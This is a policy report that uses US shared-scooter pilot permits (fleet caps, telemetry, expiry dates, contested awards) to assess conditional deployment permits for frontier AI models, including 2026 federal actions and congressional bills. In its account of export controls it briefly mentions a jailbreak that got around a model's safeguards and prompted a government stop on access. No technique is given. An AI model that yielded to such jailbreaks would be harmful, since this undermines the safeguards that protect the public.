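# Conditional Deployment Permits for Frontier AI: What the Regulation of Shared Scooters Shows

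## How cities came to license scooters, and how frontier AI is released

A conditional deployment permit allows a developer to deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) model for a fixed time, as long as the developer meets stated conditions. This report considers such permits for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Deploying a model means making it available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or only to the developer's own staff.

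Permits of this kind already exist for shared electric scooters. From 2018, many US cities let companies rent out scooters only under short trial permits, which limited how many scooters each company could put on the street and required it to send the city live data about them. Whether similar permits could work for AI depends on what each part of the permit did for scooters and on how closely AI models resemble scooters, which in some respects they hardly do.

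### Scooters without permission

Riders unlock a dockless scooter with a phone app and leave it wherever the ride ends. In September 2017 a start-up named Bird Rides began placing these scooters around Santa Monica, a coastal city next to Los Angeles, without asking the city first. A ride cost $1 plus 15 cents a minute. Bird's chief executive, Travis VanderZanden, who had worked at Uber and Lyft, later said of the strategy, "The places where there are no laws, that's where we go in." The remark appears in MuckRock's *Move fast and regulate things*, an investigation based on public records from several cities.

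VanderZanden was half right about Santa Monica. The city later acknowledged in *Looking Back at the Shared Mobility Pilot Program* (2019) that it had no local rules for this kind of service when the scooters arrived. But it did require businesses to have a licence, and prosecutors used that rule to charge Bird in December 2017. The charges, which the city announced in *City Attorney Files Criminal Complaint Against Illegal Business Operations by Bird Rides* (2017), alleged that scooters blocked sidewalks, driveways and wheelchair ramps, and that the company ignored repeated citations. Two months later Bird pleaded no contest. Etehad (2018) reported that it agreed to pay more than $300,000 in fines and to get the licences.

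At the end of March 2018, Bird, Lime and Spin put out hundreds of scooters in San Francisco almost overnight. In mid-April the city attorney sent all three companies cease-and-desist letters calling their business a public nuisance, according to Fortune's *The New Battle Between Cities and Ride Sharing Apps* (2018). The city's transport director, Reiskin (2018), counted thousands of complaints that spring in *Pilot Powered Scooter Share Permit Program*, and city workers impounded more than 500 scooters. People objected to riders on the sidewalk and to parked scooters that pedestrians tripped over or could not get past. City staff and residents also reported riders without helmets, children riding, and two people on one scooter.

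### Why a trial permit

*Cutting Bird's Wings* (Bach, 2018) described Los Angeles and San Francisco as moving toward bans. San Francisco in effect had one for a few months. Companies had to clear their scooters off the streets by 4 June 2018 or face a fine of $100 per scooter per day, and Reiskin's memo set 15 October as the latest start date for the first permits.

But a permanent ban would have ruled out something that officials thought might be useful. Reiskin wrote that scooters could cover the last stretch between a transit stop and a destination, and could cut traffic if they replaced car trips. Nobody knew the net effect on traffic, because company vehicles also had to drive around collecting, charging and redistributing the scooters. There was certainly demand, as riders in the United States took 38.5 million trips on shared scooters in 2018, according to *Guidelines for Regulating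 Shared Micromobility* (2019) by NACTO, an association of city transport officials.

After the settlement, Bird and its rival Lime operated in Santa Monica with an ordinary business licence and a vending permit, according to Streetsblog California's *Santa Monica Proposes Regulations for E-Scooters, E-Bikes* (2018). A business licence allows a company to trade, but does not by itself determine how many vehicles the company may leave on a public sidewalk or what it must tell the city about them. By June 2018 city staff wanted to replace the licence and permit with a 16-month pilot, a trial period after which the authority decides whether to renew, change or end the permission. The council approved a pilot, which the mayor argued would let the city "understand usage and operations" before writing long-term rules, as Streetsblog LA's *Santa Monica City Council Unanimously Rejects Hard Cap on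 E-Scooters* (2018) reports. The City of Santa Monica's *Santa Monica City Council Approves Shared Mobility Pilot Program* (2018) states that an emergency ordinance ended the old vending permits on 16 September, the day before the pilot was due to start.

NACTO's guidelines give the more practical reasons why most cities chose permits. A city can set up a permit faster than it can run a formal purchasing process, can attach measurable targets to it, and can revoke it fairly easily. This approach relied on existing law, since the scooters stood on public streets, where a business in most places already needs permission to trade. AI regulators may not have that advantage.

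### What the permit contained

Portland, Oregon, put the whole apparatus into one eighteen-page document, Portland Bureau of Transportation's *TRN-15.01*, which makes it a convenient specimen.

Portland required companies to get a permit before launching shared scooters. Operating them was "a privilege, not a right", and even an operator (a company renting out scooters under a city permit) that met every criterion was not guaranteed a permit. Applicants had to hand over their safety and complaint records from every other city where they had worked. Any company that launched before applying was ineligible for the entire pilot.

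The permits also had an expiry date. Portland planned a 120-day pilot, and San Francisco planned a 12-month one. NACTO recommends terms of six to twelve months, with a new application each time, so that a city can revise the conditions at every renewal.

The fleet cap limited the number of scooters on the street. Portland allowed 2,500 across all companies. San Francisco began with 1,250, about as many as the city believed were already there, and could double the cap after six months if operators met the standards in their permits. San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco announces next steps in regulating shared, powered scooters* (2018) describes the number as large enough for a proper evaluation and small enough to limit crowding. Santa Monica's council rejected a fixed cap and chose a dynamic one, which rises or falls by a published rule as measured performance changes.

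Such a rule needs measurements, which the data feed supplied. Portland required anonymised real-time data on each trip's start, end, route and speed, and records of collisions and complaints. Data that a product's owner sends regularly or continuously to a regulator is called telemetry. Los Angeles also made a live location feed a condition of its permit when it faced what a federal appeals judge called a "near-overnight invasion" of scooters (Hurwitz, 2022, *Sanchez v. LADOT*).

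Fees paid for the supervision. Portland charged $250 to apply, $5,000 for the pilot permit and 25 cents a trip. San Francisco charged more up front. According to the city transport agency's *A New Permit and Pilot Program for San Francisco's Scooters* (SFMTA, 2018), it charged $5,000 to apply, $25,000 a year and $10,000 per company towards repairs to public property.

Portland penalized operators per violation and per day. An operator had 20 minutes to move a scooter blocking a bicycle lane and 30 minutes if it blocked a pedestrian route. The bureau's director could suspend or revoke a permit immediately, and the listed grounds included consistent lawbreaking by the company's riders. Operators were therefore partly responsible for what their customers did. How far AI companies should be responsible for what their customers do is still debated.

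### How a frontier model reaches its users

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places frontier models within a larger class called foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing power to build and can then support many different applications. During training, computers adjust a huge set of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to decline certain requests. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains the files can copy them.

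Testing overlaps with training and continues afterward. The developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities, and try to get around its safeguards through prompting. Meanwhile, the company may be using the model for its own programming and research, which is called internal deployment. People outside the company may not know that this has begun.

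Release outside the company often starts with a limited preview for chosen customers or testers, followed by general access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. In both cases the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents. In an open-weight release, the developer instead publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model where the developer cannot see it. A company can also skip the preview or publish the weights on the first day.

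The developer of a hosted model can undo much of a release. In May 2024 Google switched on AI-written answers for all its US search users, and some of the answers recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Oreskovic (2024) reported in *Can we afford to let AI companies ask for forgiveness* that the company responded by limiting how much satirical and joking material fed into the results. The developer of a hosted model can also slow it down, close accounts or withdraw it entirely. In that narrow sense a hosted model is easier to recall than a scooter, which has to be physically collected.

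The developer cannot undo what the model has already done. Code that it wrote stays in other people's products, and a user who learned something dangerous from it still knows it. Similarly, a company can stop using a model internally, but that model's work may already be part of the next model. Open-weight release cannot be reversed at all, because the developer can publish a safer version but cannot delete the copies that other people hold.

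### The proposal

Under a permit system roughly like the one for scooters, a developer would apply to a public authority before offering a frontier model to anyone outside the company, and the authority could refuse. A permit would last for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and set a usage cap, meaning a limit on how much people may use the model, who may use it or what they may use it for. While the permit was in force, the developer would send the authority telemetry, pay for the supervision and face penalties for breaking the conditions. At the end of the period, the authority would renew the permit, change its terms or let it lapse.

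Internal deployment falls outside this basic version, much as a scooter company needed no street permit to ride its scooters inside its own warehouse. A legislature could include it. Open-weight release fits badly because an expiry date has little effect once other people have copies of the weights.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison for AI models, so it is best treated as an open question, but there is related work. In Axios' *Bike and scooter rules are laying the groundwork for AVs* (2018), a mobility consultant predicted that cities would extend their vehicle caps, permits and data-sharing rules to self-driving cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* has since outlined permits for those cars under which a company advances in stages based on performance data and can be sent back to an earlier stage. For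 AI itself, *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation, with official checkpoints during development and a power to order recalls, because new behaviours can appear after release. Like the scooter permit, this would include the power to refuse, but it is modelled on product approval rather than the street pilot.

The best initial reason for a permit is that it lets an authority learn while few people are exposed. A philosopher's essay in Route Fifty, *Don’t Ban New Technologies—Experiment With Them Carefully* (2019), compares about 1,500 reported scooter injuries with 38.5 million rides, or one injury in roughly 26,000 rides. The true rate was probably higher, since not every injury gets reported. If Portland's 2,500 scooters each made two trips a day for 120 days, there would be 600,000 trips and, at the reported rate, about 23 injuries. That is enough to notice and investigate,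 but far fewer than an unlimited launch might cause. Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfect AI safety policies will miss some harms, so governments need ways to find out what happens once people are using a model.

However, a scooter's harms are local and visible. Someone who trips over a scooter or cannot get a wheelchair past it calls the city, and a worker comes to look. Harm from a model may begin in a private conversation and cause damage in another country, and the person responsible may have every reason to hide it. It may also be too rare for a pilot to catch. If a model contributed to a disaster once in a hundred million conversations, a permit that allowed ten million would have only about a one in ten chance of revealing the problem, even assuming someone traced the disaster back to the model.

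How freely a new technology should be tried also depends on whether its harms can be undone. The Route Fifty essay lists both scooters and AI systems as targets of premature bans. It favors trying new technologies first, letting courts handle the early cases, and regulating if a pattern of harm emerges, which is a looser approach than a permit. But it makes an exception for irreversible damage, such as that caused by lead in children's drinking water. Bommasani and colleagues think powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm without proper safeguards, though they note that experts disagree about how likely this is. Anyone who shares that worry has a reason to want more than a small trial, because a cap on deployment makes a disaster less likely but doesn't limit how severe it would be.

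Regulators may also watch for the wrong harms. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) recalls that authorities in the early steam age feared passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. The essay still rejects waiting until the dangers of AI are clear, and argues for rules that remain tentative. A pilot is about as tentative as a rule can be, but it collects data only on the harms officials thought to ask about. With scooters, officials knew what to ask about because thousands of people had already phoned to complain.

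## The power to refuse: who may require a permit and how permits are awarded

In April 2018, San Francisco's supervisors passed a law that, as the City Attorney described it, required companies to have a permit to park shared scooters on sidewalks or in other public spaces. The city never made renting out scooters illegal, but the permit requirement covered the whole business in practice because a dockless scooter spends most of its day parked on a sidewalk. A company could have avoided the requirement by keeping its scooters in private garages and making customers return them there, but very few people would have used such a service.

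The power to refuse therefore came from control of streets and sidewalks. American cities generally manage these under authority from their states, and they were issuing permits for café tables and newspaper boxes long before shared scooters arrived. A scooter parked without a permit was private property in a place where its owner had no right to leave it, so city workers could remove it without the city first having to prove that scooters were dangerous.

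Frontier models do not occupy public space, so anyone who wants to require a permit for one needs another source of authority. In the United States, that means either a new statute or an existing one that Congress wrote for another purpose. The federal government spent the summer of 2026 trying to use an existing statute.

### Two permits for twelve applicants

Applications for San Francisco's permits were due on 7 June 2018, three days after the halt on unpermitted scooters began. The pilot allowed up to five operators, according to Government Technology's *San Francisco Chooses Scoot and Skip for E Scooters*. Twelve companies applied. Engadget's *Bird, Lime, Uber and Lyft strike out on SF scooter permits* (2018) lists among them Bird, Lime and Spin, which had all launched without permission that spring, as well as Uber's subsidiary Jump and Lyft.

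City staff then read the applications, which totaled more than 800 pages according to SFBay's *Newcomers score first round of SF scooter permits*, and rated every applicant against the same criteria. The transport director said the criteria reflected the values of safety, equity, accountability and the protection of shared public space, according to CBS News' *San Francisco Selects 2 Companies For Electric Scooter Pilot Program*. At the end of August, twelve weeks after the deadline, the city chose Scoot and Skip and allowed each to put out 625 scooters for the first six months.

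The SFMTA left three of the five places empty. It said no other application had "substantially exceeded" its standards to the extent that the two successful ones had. An applicant could evidently meet the standards and still be refused, which gave the agency a great deal of discretion over somebody's business.

Skip had launched only in cities that had given it permission. Scoot had rented out larger, moped-style scooters in San Francisco for almost six years and, according to Engadget, had a well-established relationship with city officials. All three companies that had embarrassed the city in March were refused permits. These decisions can be read as sensible use of evidence, because a company's past behaviour is a decent guide to whether it will keep to a permit, or as favouritism, with officials rewarding people they knew and punishing people who had annoyed them. Both could be partly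 true, and the scores alone could not settle the question, because the same officials had chosen what to score.

Lime took the second view. Its chief executive complained to KQED that the city had picked "inexperienced scooter operators that plan to learn on the job", and the company said it would appeal. In October it also asked a San Francisco court for an emergency order to stop the permits, arguing that officials had used the selection to punish it. The judge refused, and the pilot started on 15 October with the two winners. The denial left open whether the selection was fair, but it meant that Lime had to contest the decision while its rivals were already collecting fares.

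The city's best defence against claims of bias was the record the SFMTA published: its policy memo, an evaluation of each company, a table of ratings, the original applications and the letters to the applicants. Anyone who suspected bias could compare Lime's application with its ratings. Publication cannot stop an official from favouring a friend, but it makes favouritism harder to hide and gives rejected applicants evidence they can use to contest the decision.

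Seattle held a similar contest in 2020. Nine companies applied, staff spent about a month ranking them, and the city invited the top three to seek permits for 500 scooters each, according to the Seattle Department of Transportation's *SDOT invites three scooter share companies to seek permits* (2020). Contests like these make sense when sidewalk space is scarce and every operator's scooters take up some of it.

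Unlike a scooter permit, approval of one company's AI model does not use up room that another company needs, so a regulator could approve every model that meets a set standard. That would leave less scope for favouritism, because approving one company would not mean rejecting another. But developers would have little reason to do more than pass, whereas scooter companies competing for a few permits promised discounts for low-income riders, data for the city and privacy for customers.

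### Washington's summer of 2026

The federal government at first promised not to license AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with striking cybersecurity abilities, and concern about it led to Executive Order 14409, dated 2 June. The order created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). It also included a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

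The disclaimer prevents officials from finding a licensing power in that section of the order, but it does not affect any powers they hold under other laws. Officials used one of those powers ten days later.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies an individual company that it now needs an export licence for particular products, in this case the Mythos and Fable models. Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. A jailbreak, or a way of getting around a model's safeguards, prompted the letter. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that another company had found the jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

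Access to Fable then stopped worldwide, even for Americans, which is odd for an export rule. One likely reason is that US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and a company selling access over the internet may not know its users' nationalities. A letter was enough to stop access to a hosted model, whereas San Francisco had needed trucks to remove scooters.

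The government eventually lifted the restrictions. Sexton notes that it neither explained the decision nor said what had changed to make the model safe. Other developers could learn from the episode that the government could stop a release, but not how to avoid having their own releases stopped.

OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter. On 26 June the company announced that, at the government's request, it would first release a preview to a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for broad release. The Center for American Progress treats that as the moment when government approval became normal practice. GPT-5.6 had in effect spent twelve days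 under a conditional deployment permit that limited who could use it, although no law provided for such a permit and nobody had issued one.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the president. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The White House task force set a deadline of 31 December for the auditors, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also reports. Hiring an auditor is a condition on the company and does not by itself decide whether the company may release a given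 model.

### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress concludes that this amounts to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The center is a liberal organization that consistently criticizes President Trump, so its description deserves some checking.

A good deal supports this view. The government asked a company to hold back a product, and the company did so until the government agreed to its release. Hashim and colleagues, who are not making a case against the president, describe a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach. A business that has just seen a rival lose its main products overnight can also infer a threat that nobody has stated.

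But two parts of the claim are too strong. "Licensing" usually means that acting without permission is unlawful, and OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The timing makes it reasonable to infer that OpenAI held back out of fear, but does not prove it. The action against Anthropic came after the models were available, so it looks more like a recall than a refused application. "Without a statute" also goes too far, because Congress did pass a law on export controls, though it has not given anyone the job of approving releases at home. The think tank's own wording, "without any explicit statutory authority", is more careful.

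So the administration had acquired the power to refuse without the parts of a permit system that let an applicant prepare for a refusal or challenge one. There was no published standard, no deadline for a decision, no written reasons and no obvious place to appeal. OpenAI's customers got a post from Altman, whereas San Francisco gave a losing scooter company a letter and all of its ratings.

Sexton suspects that the treatment was also unequal. The memo argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 yet met no such order, and that Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon. For the similarity, the memo cites a comparison of how well the models write code, which is weak evidence of how easily someone could get past their safeguards. But nobody outside government can rule out the suspicion either. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action on Mythos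 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mostly to the secrecy and the lack of any check.

### What Congress has proposed

Congress is considering several replacements, none of which had become law as of early December 2026. The first complete proposal was the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. Trahan has since revised it, and the two versions differ enough to need separate treatment.

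The July version of the bill requires no approval before release. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement every year and pay a fee before it could build or deploy a frontier model. Officials could not reject a complete and truthful statement, so this requirement resembles the ordinary business licence that Santa Monica found inadequate for scooters. The developer would also publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, no later than the day of release. For the largest developers, government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. These auditors could not stop a release, but one that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

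Only the Secretary could block a model, by emergency order, and only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Roughly, this means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would carry the burden of proof at the hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the matter until the Secretary issued a final order. One federal court in Washington could then overturn the order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.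 A developer could therefore wait about six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right.

San Francisco's scooter permits expired unless the city renewed them, so scooters had to leave the street if officials were too slow, overworked or unsure to act. Under the July bill, the prohibition expires instead, so the model can return to use if officials fail to act for the same reasons.

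The July bill would also have blocked what happened in June. It makes the emergency order the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Export controls imposed on that ground would be unenforceable. An official might still be able to restrict a model for another reason, but would at least have to state that reason.

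A statute can take power away from the government as well as grant it. When a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it already was.

Three more texts appeared in the first days of December. One was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte no longer formally backs. On 2 December, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues compare the three, and the table sets their account beside the July text.

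| | Who tests the model | How the government can stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private auditors, for the largest developers | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | Overridden on transparency, auditing and incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private auditors | Power to block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Left standing |
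| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | No release without approval | Left standing |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Secretary of Commerce may block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Left standing |

Of these, MONITOR is the closest to the scooter permit, because a developer has to ask first. The SAFE AI draft goes further in other ways. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment too, against safety standards set by the government, and it would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of the draft's other provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than the time since Anthropic announced Mythos.

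The effect of an approval bill depends heavily on what happens if the regulator fails to answer. If no answer counts as a refusal, an understaffed agency can keep a harmless model off the market for months without ever deciding anything. If no answer by a deadline counts as approval, a model can be released unexamined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework on this point. The framework requires CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to examine each frontier model before release, but CAISI cannot block a model, and the developer may go ahead if the examination runs late. The requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. A later deadline would help a little. More funding would help more, since CAISI's budget is $15 million and Sexton thinks it needs at least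 $100 million a year.

### Whether a state could do it instead

Local governments issued scooter permits, so Portland could try one design while San Francisco tried another. States are the nearest equivalent for AI. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Requiring a state permit to release a model would go much further.

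The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from requiring developers to obtain approval as a condition of releasing a model, if the requirement related to catastrophic risk. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. A broader draft in June, the Great American AI Act, had met fierce resistance for overriding state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written, because it overrode so much state law. Conservatives objected too, and Representative Chip Roy of Texas called overriding the states a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

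In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that still paired a federal power to block models with an override of state AI laws. By December, all three leading bills had dropped the override. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

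A state that required permits for AI models would have less power to enforce them than a city has with scooters. It could forbid a company to offer a model to its residents, but it couldn't physically remove the model as a city removes scooters from its sidewalks, and people can disguise where they are connecting from. Courts may also strike down state laws that burden trade between states too heavily. And if California refused a model that Texas allowed, a disaster caused by that model could still reach California. For harms that large, the power to refuse a permit makes most sense at the national level, with the states as a backstop in case Congress does nothing.

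### Should anyone have to ask first?

Sexton argues for mandatory vetting mostly by comparison with cars, medicines and nuclear plants, which the United States checks before the public is exposed to them. A voluntary scheme, by contrast, lets an AI company leave whenever it likes. The memo recommends time-limited, reversible decisions and early access for defenders of critical infrastructure, which comes close to a conditional deployment permit. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could help with the hardest part of vetting, deciding on the tests a model must pass, which are harder to agree on than brake tests for cars.

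The events of 2026 make vivid the objection that officials could abuse their power. Under an unpublished system, the Center for American Progress points out, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and exclude the Democratic National Committee. A president could also delay one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The usual reply is that the White House can already do these things, so a statute requiring published reasons and court review could only improve matters. This reply is convincing against critics of emergency orders, but less so as a defense of a bill like MONITOR. In June, someone had to decide to send a letter in order to intervene, whereas universal approval would give officials power over every frontier release, including those that worry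 nobody.

Having private auditors do the testing might limit political influence, but the developers would be paying them. To address this, the July bill would have the government revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor verified turn out to fall short, unless the auditor had warned of the problem. That gives auditors a reason to be strict, but the final decision would still be political because a member of the president's cabinet would make it.

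Delay is another drawback of permits. San Francisco took twelve weeks to judge a dozen written applications for scooters, a fairly simple product. Sexton concedes that new models arrive every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. The government cleared GPT-5.6 in twelve days, which suggests that review can be quick, but without knowing what officials checked, it is hard to tell whether they reviewed much. Early access for selected users reduces the harm from delay, since the people defending hospitals and power grids would not have to wait until a model is approved for everyone.

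Critics of licensing also expect it to protect dominant companies. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) welcomes the fact that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation", but a suspicious reader will wonder why they want it. The evidence from scooters is mixed. San Francisco rejected the best-known scooter companies and chose two smaller ones, so its discretion did little to protect the largest companies. However, the two it chose were then the only scooter companies in the city.

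A pass-or-fail test would avoid that problem, and a size threshold can spare newcomers much of the expense. The July FRONTIER Act applied its audit provisions only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An earlier Senate bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, also stated that its rules should not shut out new entrants. The drawback of such exemptions is that a small company with a dangerous model may escape the test, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue.

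A free speech objection could defeat a licensing law outright. US courts are deeply suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish, because a censor can then silence people without having to prove anything. In one of the leading cases, *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's rule that let the mayor grant or refuse annual permits for newspaper vending boxes on public property, because it set no effective limits on the mayor's reasons for refusing. So even on its own property, a city has less power to refuse a permit when the object carries speech. San Francisco never had to meet that test for scooters, which don't carry speech.

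Courts have not settled whether a frontier model is more like the newspaper box or the scooter. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that requiring an export licence for encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled. The panel had stressed that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads model weights that way, so a developer would probably have a stronger case arguing that the model's output is speech. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

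Supporters of vetting can reply that they want to judge what a model enables people to do, such as break into a power grid, not its opinions. That distinction would help in court, because in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in public parks in part because it applied regardless of what the speakers wanted to say. The rule also listed the grounds for refusal, required a decision within 28 days with written reasons, and allowed an appeal. A licensing statute for AI could copy all of these features.

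None of this was publicly visible in the arrangement of summer 2026, which raises worries about both speech and abuse. The administration had already issued an executive order against "woke AI". The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to what a model says as a condition of its release. A developer waiting to release a product, with no way to appeal, would have strong reasons to make the changes and not disclose them.

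## Time limits: what a pilot can teach and what happens when it ends

A city that wants to revoke an open-ended permit has to find a reason and defend it, often against a company with good lawyers. If the permit expires on a date set at the start, the company has to persuade the city to let it stay, and the city does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule.

Portland ended its 120-day scooter pilot on schedule. In October 2018, Portland Bureau of Transportation's *PBOT releases results e-scooter user survey* (2018) announced that shared scooters would be unavailable from 21 November, the day after the pilot ended, while the bureau decided whether they had a long-term place in the city. The scooters returned in late April. The companies earned nothing from scooters in Portland for those five months, and the city did not need to revoke any permits.

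An expiry date also forces officials to make a decision they might otherwise put off for years, and lets them change the terms without a new law. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *2018 E-Scooter Findings Report*, each company was supposed to place at least 100 scooters a day in East Portland and offer a low-income fare. The companies often missed the scooter target and enrolled only 43 people in the discount plans. The bureau could respond by revising its own administrative rule and application form before anyone applied again.

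Short terms discourage investment, however. A scooter company that may have to leave a city in four months has little reason to pay for sturdier scooters or parking racks. An AI developer's customers would likewise hesitate to build a product on a model whose permit might soon lapse.

### What Portland, Chicago and England measured

During Portland's four-month pilot, people took 700,369 trips on 2,043 scooters. Willamette Week's *E-Scooters Will Return to Portland This Spring* (2019) reports that scooter injuries accounted for roughly 5% of 3,220 visits to emergency rooms and urgent care clinics for traffic injuries. That is about 160 visits, or one for every 4,400 trips. This is around six times the national rate of reported injuries in the Route Fifty essay, probably because the county health department searched clinic records instead of relying on reports. The transport bureau received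 only 43 reports of collisions.

The bureau had set four objectives in advance: less congestion, fewer deaths and serious injuries, better access for underserved residents, and less pollution. But it gave them no figures, so nobody could say beforehand what result would count as failure. The county's environmental health director judged the risks similar to those of other kinds of transport, and 62% of residents in a citywide poll viewed scooters positively. The pilot also drew complaints about sidewalk riding, bad parking and poor service in East Portland. The bureau decided to run a second, longer pilot.

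It did so partly because 34% of local riders said they had taken a scooter instead of driving or hailing a ride. That is encouraging for a city that wants fewer cars, but the figure depends on riders accurately reporting what they would otherwise have done. Portland had no comparison group, such as a similar district without scooters, to check their answers against.

Chicago's first pilot allowed a comparison because the city confined it to neighbourhoods on the west and northwest sides. It ran from 15 June to 15 October 2019, with ten companies and 2,500 scooters. Center for Neighborhood Technology's *What We Learned from Chicago's E-scooter Pilot Program* compares ride-hailing in the pilot area with the rest of the city. If scooters were replacing many ride-hailing trips, ride-hailing should have grown more slowly inside the area. It grew by 21% inside and 22% outside. The one-point gap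 leaves room for some replaced trips, but it gives little support to the idea that scooters noticeably reduced ride-hailing. The comparison does not cover private cars.

Chicago's injury figures were very close to Portland's. Streetsblog Chicago's *Main finding of Chicago's dockless scooter pilot* (2020) gives 821,615 rides and 192 reported injuries, or one for every 4,300 rides. Use fell steeply over the pilot's four months, according to CBS News' *Chicago To Launch Second E-Scooter Pilot Program This Summer*. Fading novelty probably explains some of the decline, and the weather may too. A one-month trial in June would have badly overestimated demand.

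Like Portland, Chicago set aims for its pilot but no threshold for success. The City of Chicago's *E-Scooter Pilot Evaluation* (2020) describes a test of whether scooters fit the city's priorities on access, congestion and emissions. Its main conclusion was that the city needed a second pilot.

The second Chicago pilot began in August 2020. *Chicago 2020 E-scooter Pilot* (City of Chicago, 2020) reports that riders had taken 464,318 trips by the halfway point. The pilot area was four times as large as the first pilot's, there were far more scooters, the season was different and there was a pandemic, so comparing the two years could not isolate the effect of any new rule. In 2021 the city council voted to allow scooter rentals permanently.

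Portland had a similar difficulty in its second pilot. Multnomah County Health Department's *Scooter-related Injuries in Multnomah County* (2019) reports 46 visits in the first 66 days, or 1.8 per 10,000 trips, compared with about 2.3 the year before. With so few injuries, the true rate could plausibly have been between about 1.3 and 2.4, so scooters may not have become any safer. In September 2020 the bureau nonetheless outlined plans for a permanent system, according to Streetsblog USA's *Bike Infrastructure Key to E-scooter Usage in Portland* (2020).

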